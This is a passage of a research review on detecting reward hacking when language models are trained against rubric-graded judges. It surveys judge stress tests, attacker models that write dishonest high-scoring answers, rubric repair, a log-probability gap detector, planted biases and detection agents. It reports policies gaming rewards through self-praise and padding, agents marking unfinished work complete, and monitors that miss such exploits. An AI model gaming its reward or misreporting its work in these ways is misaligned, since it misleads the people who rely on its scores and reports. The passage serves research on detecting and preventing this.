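In science, naming an item added nothing to the reward, with 195 of the 300 edits leaving it unchanged, yet the trained policy still lost 11.2 points. The paper attributes this loss to the reward for extra material. That explanation fits writing poorly, because extra material raised the reward more there than in science, but quality rose. Adding material to the writing answers also lowered their pass rate on the criterion against redundancy by 37.5 points, the largest drop in any domain, so the edits did not predict that writing would improve.

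The improvement in writing may occur because writing policies work new material into the text instead of appending it. To test this, the researchers checked whether the reward depends on placement. In 35 closely matched medical cases, added material earned 41.4 points at the end of an answer and 40.3 inside it. Placement also made little difference in science, so the improvement in writing remains unexplained.

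Edits were more informative for comparing rewards within medicine. The paper reports both the edit results and the appropriateness after training for seven medical rewards. Rewards that penalised the needless test more heavily tended to produce more appropriate policies, with a rank correlation of 0.79. So did rewards that gave less credit for naming an item, with a correlation of 0.68. Seven rewards are too few to establish a rule, especially as several are variants of one another, but a developer would use the test in this way to choose between rewards before paying for a training run.

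### How often do judges respond to damage?

Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges, mostly inexpensive models, could tell when scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some damaging edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

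Three people decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed, without knowing which version was the original. The researchers kept an edit if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 of 288 damaging edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones. Each judge gave numerical grades, and the researchers set its cut-off so that at least 90 per cent of verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits. This makes the judges more comparable, because a judge whose cut-off was too easily triggered would otherwise look sensitive.

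On average, judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 per cent of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of damaging ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of changed verdicts after damaging edits, at 56.1 per cent. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 9.3 per cent, although it was among the most stable under harmless edits. Judges changed their verdicts more often when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all" (44.5 per cent), than when it deleted a hedge (21.0 per cent). If the judges used in rubric training share this weakness, a policy could sound more certain than the evidence allows while losing few points.

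*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developers can use to run similar tests on their own judges. The tool varies four things, and a change in score means something different for each.

| What changes | Harmless edit | Damaging edit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's prompt | Ask for step-by-step reasoning | None built in |
| Rubric | Reorder independent criteria | None built in |
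| User's request | Add a few typing errors | Add a requirement that the answer doesn't meet |
| Answer | Change the tone | Insert an unsupported claim |

The tool has 16 kinds of harmless edit and 7 kinds of damaging edit. It first grades the unedited items several times to measure the judge's ordinary inconsistency. One model then writes the edits and another rejects those that don't do what they should. The tool uses damaging edits only when a score has room to fall, and doesn't use them for judges that compare two answers, since the worse answer can get worse without changing the verdict.

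On conversations from MT-Bench, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after 2.4 per cent of harmless edits, compared with 12.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But Gemma also detected fewer of the damaging edits, 53.0 per cent compared with DeepSeek's 68.9 per cent, so stability alone does not show which judge is better. Accurate judges can also miss damaging edits. DeepSeek correctly judged 98 per cent of answers to school mathematics problems, yet it detected 67.6 per cent of the damage when Kimi K3 wrote the edits and 48.6 per cent when Qwen 3.8 Max wrote them. The detection rate therefore depends on the edits as well as the judge.

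The results also depend on how large a score change each test tolerates. In a worked example with a ten-point scale, Hassell and colleagues counted a one-point change after a harmless edit as stable, but counted any fall after a damaging edit as a detection. A judge that lowered its score by one point after every edit would pass both tests every time. Comparing the average fall after each kind of edit would reveal the problem. In the same example, reordering the rubric changed 15.9 per cent of verdicts, compared with 4.0 per cent when the judging was repeated without changes, and one answer's average score dropped from 9.5 to 2.0.

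A paper associated with the phrase "evaluator stress tests" has circulated under more than one title, so its figures need care. The version titled *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports 78.4 per cent precision and 81.7 per cent recall for detectors that look for suspicious behaviour in recorded games and simulated control tasks. The detectors do this, for instance, by comparing the reward with a separately measured true objective. The figures do not measure how well edits to written answers reveal a faulty rubric.

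### Letting a model look for the exploit

A fixed list of edits covers only the faults its author thought of. An alternative is to give a capable model the rubric and ask it to write a bad answer that scores well. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with 169 tasks where the supplied evidence can't support the conclusion the user demands, and answering honestly means saying that it can't.

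In one task, the user asks for a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", which wrongly treated the lack of trials as proof of no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, and an attacker, Claude Opus 5, writes an answer to maximise the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 then grades this answer and a prepared honest one. Another copy of Opus checks the attacker's answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims, which neither the rubric writer nor the attacker has seen. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks those rules and scores at least as high as the honest one.

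Attacks succeeded against 8 to 26 per cent of rubrics on 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. Against rubrics written by the three Claude models with a published breakdown, attacks succeeded on 52 to 60 per cent of the tasks with insufficient evidence and on none of the tasks with a false premise. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, attacks succeeded against 36 to 98 per cent of rubrics. A generic rubric that required a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64 per cent of these tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can give an attacker a list of false claims to make.

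Rubrics written from the lists of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited on the 45 tasks. This suggests that better rubrics are possible, but the comparison favours these rubrics because the same lists determined which attacks counted as dishonest.

The share of rubrics counted as exploited depended heavily on which model did the final check. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, it was 33.3 per cent with Opus, 66.7 per cent with Gemini and 75.6 per cent with GPT-5.6. Gemini and GPT-5.6 also flagged every attack that Opus flagged, so the disagreement was about how many more attacks were dishonest. Whether a rubric held also depended partly on chance in how it was written. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, 27 tasks had both rubrics that failed and rubrics that held.

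An attacker told to cheat is also a harsher test than ordinary sampling. In a small follow-up on 18 of the difficult tasks, a model that had never seen the rubric wrote five answers to each, and the answers were scored with the rubric. On 13 tasks at least one answer was honest, and an honest answer scored highest every time. With only 13 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. The other five tasks had no honest answer to select. Picking the best of five answers also tests the rubric much less severely than training does, since training changes the model that writes the answers.

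### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that automatically finds and fixes flaws in a rubric. An attacker writes a complete answer that passes every criterion but fails the task, and names the fault. A quality judge that hasn't seen the rubric checks that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds pass without a change.

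In one example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the city's name, so the answer earns full marks. The repaired rubric also checks what the answer says about the city's location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the original rubrics identified the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time and the repaired ones 77.1 per cent. Most of the improvement depended on writing out actual bad answers. When the attacker only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. When it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate fault, accuracy was 72.8 per cent. The gain didn't come from longer rubrics, which grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark.

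The repaired rubrics also did well in training. The researchers trained three small policies on 2,000 user queries with rubrics from several methods, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the 7-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 28.9 to 33.6 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for the original rubrics. On HealthBench-Hard, all three policies improved in communication quality, which often suffers when a policy pads its answers.

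This is good evidence that the rubrics improved, but indirect evidence about hacking. The study doesn't compare the training score with a second measure over time, so it can't show whether hacking began later or not at all. The same underlying model also attacked the rubric, judged quality, and repaired and reviewed the rubric, so any fault it can't detect will remain after every round.

### What an audit can miss

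Edits often change more than intended. Chen and colleagues wanted to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but the model that wrote the edits inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In a first batch of 46 edits, human readers judged that 67.4 per cent changed how much the sentence claimed. Three new prompts didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected listed phrases cut the rate to 10.9 per cent.

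Even then, the readers disagreed about whether extra detail is harmless, and Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit that added length. Their 94.5 per cent stability figure therefore doesn't cover length, the feature that rubric training changes most visibly. Whether added length should affect a score also depends on the rubric. In Hassell and colleagues' worked example, the planning model left out length edits because the rubric rewarded depth.

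A more basic limit of controlled edits is that they test only exploits that a person or model has already thought of. Few auditors would have guessed that a policy could earn full marks by writing outlines instead of answers. Training searches much more widely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes medical runs that graded eight answers to each of 64 prompts at each of 300 steps, 153,600 in all. A trick that appears by chance in one answer in 10,000 would appear about 15 times in such a run, and each success would make the trick more likely to appear again.

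The audit also starts from the base model's answers, but the policy's answers soon change during training. An edit that earns 7 points at first may earn nothing once every answer includes it, and a combination that the base model never produces may become common. Repeating the edits on answers from several checkpoints would catch some of these changes, and auditors can add each new exploit that readers find in training to the list for the next rubric.

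## Can hacking be detected without a better judge?

A developer who can't afford a stronger judge or a panel of raters can still use the policy and its training log. Mahmoud and colleagues built a check that uses the policy's word probabilities, and Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the log for signs of an exploit.

### The self-internalization gap

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so a developer can compute how probable any piece of text is under the model. Mahmoud and colleagues use this to measure how closely the answers that the policy writes without the rubric resemble those it writes with the rubric in front of it. They repeat four steps at each checkpoint:

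1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 evaluation prompts. The instructions tell it to follow the criteria, stay truthful and not mention the rubric.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each answer, with the rubric still in the instructions.
3. Remove the rubric, so that the policy sees only the prompt, and compute the same average for the same answer.
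4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the differences over all 3,000 answers.

Writing $\ell_j$ for the average log-probability per token of answer $j$, and $N$ for the number of answers, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\ell_j^{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_j^{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Suppose the answers have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.4, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about two-thirds as probable ($e^{-0.4} = 0.67$). The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric. If training moves the gap to −0.2, the policy's ordinary writing has become more like its rubric-guided writing. The negative of the gap estimates the per-token Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

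### How well the gap tracked the reference score

In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Correlations this high are easy to get because most of the variation comes from early training, when almost every measure improves. For example, the curve $1 - e^{-t/100}$, which always rises with the training step $t$, correlates at 0.98 with the ten reference scores that Mahmoud and colleagues list for the weak-judge medical run, even though those scores end below their peak.

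The timing of the peak is better evidence. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, both peaked partway through training, but the training score kept rising until the end or very near it, so it gave no reason to stop. With the strong judge, all three measures peaked late. The panel's scores can't locate the peak much more precisely than 100 steps. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score was 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350.

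A developer needs to know how much quality would be lost by stopping training at the wrong time. In the weak-judge medical runs with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the one the panel rated highest. The checkpoint with the highest training score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The gap was the better guide at every size, though choosing by it would have gained less than two points on the panel's score. A developer also recognises a peak only after training past it, so using the gap requires saving earlier checkpoints.

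The gap could close because the rubric-guided answers got worse during training, even if the policy's ordinary answers didn't improve. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade the rubric-guided answers from the weak-judge runs. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. The untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and training did not close that difference.

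Growth in answer length doesn't explain why the gap kept closing with the strong judge but stalled with the weak one. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one.

### Limits of using the policy as its own yardstick

The gap depends on the same rubric as the reward, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. If the criteria reward coverage and don't penalize padding, a policy given the criteria will write long, thorough answers, and a policy that learns to do this without seeing them will appear to improve. This happened in the strong-judge runs, where the gap kept closing although rubric-free judges preferred the base model's answers. The panel graded the rubric-guided answers only against the rubric, so their high scores don't show that readers would like them.

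A stalled gap also doesn't identify the cause. The gap stalls when a policy starts exploiting its judge, but it would also stall if the policy had simply learned all it could. Either is a reason to stop training, but only hacking is a reason to repair the judge.

The method could also miss a trick that appears in only some answers. Suppose a policy without the rubric writes a rubric-style answer half the time and a worthless trick the other half. Each rubric-style answer is then half as probable as it would be with the rubric, which lowers its total log-probability by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Averaged over 500 tokens, the gap is only about −0.001, which looks like near-perfect agreement. The method presumably worked in these runs because the weak-judge policies changed how they wrote most of their answers.

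The gap also stops being an independent check if the model is trained to close it. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a method that nearly does this, training a policy to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that is given the rubric. The method beat ordinary rubric rewards on HealthBench, which suggests that rubric-guided answers are a useful target. But a small gap after such training shows only that the training worked as designed, and it doesn't guarantee a high rubric score. When Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a policy to match a larger teacher that was given the rubric, the policy's score levelled off well below the teacher's and below the score from training directly on the rubric.

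### Planting a bias to date the onset

To test whether a detector finds hacking at the right time, researchers need runs in which they know when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues get such runs from CHERRL, the environment described earlier, which adds 0.5 to an ordinary judge's "clean" score when an answer contains a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four features (particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part format) on both HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight settings.

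Six of the eight produced hacking. The exceptions were friendly tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy seldom produced these features on those tasks, so training had little to reinforce.

They date the onset using the reward gap (the average difference between the biased and clean scores) and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature, which a program finds by matching text patterns. After smoothing both over five steps, they look for the first step at which the gap has reached 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the share has reached 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent. Each of the twelve threshold combinations gives a step. They take the most common step as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

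| Setting | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |

The two signals are less independent than they seem, because the reward gap is always half the share of answers that earn the bonus. Both measure how common the feature has become, not whether quality has stopped improving. The rule therefore identifies when an exploit spreads, which can be before or after it starts to do harm.

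On VerInstruct, the three-part format spread so gradually that the choice of thresholds moves the estimated onset by up to 142 steps, so any single onset step for such a run is mostly a convention. Five of the researchers also independently rated how strongly the exploit showed in 120 answers, without knowing the training step. They agreed closely, which shows that people can recognise these exploits consistently but doesn't confirm the onset steps that the rule gives.

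### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

The odds ratio in the table compares how common a feature is in good and poor answers early in training, counting an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5. It is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does, so a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

To see why this could affect the onset, suppose that half of 100 answers are good and score 1, the rest score 0, and 15 answers contain the feature. If 10 of those 15 are good, the odds ratio is 2.25, and with the bonus the 15 average 1.17, which is 0.59 above the average for all 100. If only 5 are good, the odds ratio is 0.44 and the 15 average 0.26 above the overall average. GRPO reinforces the feature in both cases, but much more weakly in the second, because the lower quality of the answers with the feature offsets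 part of the bonus.

The results mostly fit this explanation. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers and took more than 450 steps to become common, while friendly closings on HealthBench took 68. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but six runs are too few to rule out chance.

The relation also depends on how many early training steps are used to calculate the odds ratio. The table uses the first 60. With only the first 30, the odds ratio rises to 1.01 for the format on VerInstruct and falls to 0.78 for the chosen words on HealthBench. The format should then have caught on first, but it took 210 steps longer than the chosen words did.

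How easily the policy can produce a feature also matters for how quickly the exploit spreads. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded in at least 95 per cent of attempts for words, tone and self-praise, but in only 66 per cent for the format. The format was also the only exploit that did not spread rapidly after its onset. For the chosen words on HealthBench, a larger bonus led to an earlier onset, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

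Each onset comes from a single run, and repeated runs can differ widely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 runs that trained models to write code in environments with planted loopholes. It defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers cheat. For each of eight training set-ups, the median onset of five of its ten runs differed from that of the other five by 24 per cent on average. The difference between steps 91 and 116 in CHERRL could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between 68 and 478 is probably too large to be chance.

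Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that cheats more often before training doesn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. The order of the training prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt all changed the timing. More answers per prompt tended to make the onset earlier, probably because a rare trick is then more likely to appear and earn a reward.

### A benchmark that barely moved

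General benchmarks often failed to detect the damage in Wang and colleagues' runs. The policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, but on Arena-Hard it scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model (10.3) and a policy trained without the bias (8.5).

Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploits also misled Arena-Hard's judge. If that judge also gives self-praise higher scores, its bias could hide a loss of quality. The benchmark may also have been too coarse. With 500 questions and a score near 10 per cent, the margin of error is roughly 2.6 points, larger than most of the differences between the policies. The damage did show up on WritingBench, another general benchmark, where all six hacked policies scored below both the untrained model and the policy trained without a bias.

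### Searching the log for a change

Wang and colleagues' detection agent is a language model with tools for reading answers, counting words, running short programs and tracking its hypotheses. They gave it only what an ordinary training log would contain: the step, prompt, answer, training score and rubric. They removed the clean score and every trace of the bonus.

In its successful searches, the agent first samples answers from early, middle and late in training and looks for a new habit. It then counts how often the habit occurs at different steps, finds the stretch where the count rises, and samples that stretch more densely. In one HealthBench run, it found that late answers tended to close with an invitation containing "feel free", and it traced the phrase back to step 91, the same step as the reference onset.

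Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on several models. They also tested a monitor that reads three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The monitor judges each step separately and can't go back to look at another. The table shows how many onsets each method missed and its total error over those it found.

| Method | Missed | Total error (steps) | Error outside the range |
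|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 120 | 11 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 6 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 0 of 6 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 0 of 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 0 of 6 | 420 | 329 |
| Monitor reading one step at a time | 3 of 6 | 217 | 172 |

The best agent's dates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, whereas guessing the same step for every run would have given a total error of at least 964. The gradual format run accounted for 82 of the agent's 120 steps of error, though its date for that run still fell within the range.

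The monitor's 217-step error covers only the three onsets it detected, all on VerInstruct. A version that was also given the training score missed the same three onsets and was off by 300 steps on the others. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the same logs, the monitor's onset dates typically varied by about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent.

Comparing training steps matters because the exploits look harmless in a single answer. A doctor might end a message by inviting further questions, but if the share of answers ending that way rises from one in 20 at step 50 to 16 in 20 at step 150, something in training has rewarded it. Every method that could compare steps, including coding agents not specially designed for the task, found all six exploits.

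However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to the monitor, which read about 100,000 tokens per run while the agent used 1.7 million. Some of the difference may come from the agent reading more. Evidence from code is consistent with Wang and colleagues' explanation. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested whether models detect exploits better when they see several attempts together. The best model's detection rate was 63 per cent with other attempts to compare and 45 per cent without, according to Kezendirane's summary in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026).

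Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is not enough to date the onset of hacking. In a development run, an agent using an older model made this comparison and correctly concluded that the policy was hacking, since the exploit was obvious by the last checkpoint. But the agent had not looked for when the exploit began, and it gave the onset as step 631 instead of 116.

An agent can also identify when hacking began but get the cause wrong. In the HealthBench run with self-praise, the agent using Qwen3.5-397B was off by only one step but blamed a formatting template. A developer who acted on that alarm would have stopped training at the right time but then fixed the wrong part of the reward.

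### Would it raise alarms about healthy runs?

The test can't show how often the detectors raise false alarms, because Wang and colleagues gave them only the six runs with hacking. A detector that raised an alarm on every log would also have missed none. The agent can finish without raising an alarm, but the published results don't show how often it would do so on a run without hacking.

Suitable logs for a false-alarm test existed, since two settings with a planted bias produced no hacking and the researchers also trained a policy on each dataset without any bias. But even four runs without hacking would have been a weak test, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53 per cent if none of them raised a false alarm.

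The rate matters because, if most runs are healthy, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, just as they can when checking claims.

Some alarms in the hacking runs came too early. In the HealthBench run with self-praise, Claude Code with Haiku raised an alarm at step 158, about 300 steps too early, because answers were getting longer. With Opus, it raised an alarm 180 steps early in the VerInstruct format run because of Markdown padding. At those points, the policy may have been exploiting a weakness in the clean judge that nobody had planted. But training normally changes how a policy writes, so a detector that looks for change will find many harmless changes.

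Studies of individual agent attempts show that false alarms can be common. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model given only an agent's task, actions and result missed 65 per cent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 per cent of the legitimate attempts. The log often doesn't show how the grader worked, so the model couldn't identify which actions had affected the score.

Kezendirane tested whether monitors can distinguish hacking from honest failure. An agent had to reconcile delivery records and could raise its visible score by dropping difficult orders from the list or marking unfinished ones as complete. It could also earn an undeserved score through ordinary mistakes. With one prompt, an 8-billion-parameter monitor caught 13 of 14 attempted exploits but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 exploits. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1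 Flash-Lite, caught 9 exploits and flagged 1 honest failure.

Gemini did much worse on an exploit that its instructions didn't mention. The agent padded its list with extra orders and completed those. Gemini flagged none of the 25 attempts, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. In rubric training too, a model checking the answers could notice a new habit and fail to recognise it as an exploit.

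*EvalStop* (2026) ran a fuller test, applying a stopping rule to a mixture of hacking and healthy runs. The rule wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. But the runs were simulated, and the rule relies on scores from a separate evaluation, which a developer without a trustworthy second measure doesn't have.

### How far the results extend

CHERRL's exploits were probably easier to find than many real ones. Each run had one planted bias, most of the exploits left plain traces such as a repeated phrase, and the policy was always the same 4-billion-parameter model. The bonus was also very large, at half the clean judge's scale. In the audit of clinical answers described earlier, naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by only 0.07. A real judge may have dozens of such small biases, and a policy that exploits each of them slightly might never show a sharp change.

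Even in the easy case, six successes out of six are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39 per cent. But the agent costs only about five US cents per run, so a developer loses little by trying it, provided that someone checks the alarms.

A controlled edit, such as adding a suspect friendly closing to some early answers, can often provide that check without a better judge. This helps less when the suspected exploit is extra medical detail, because deciding whether the detail improves an answer again requires someone able to judge it.
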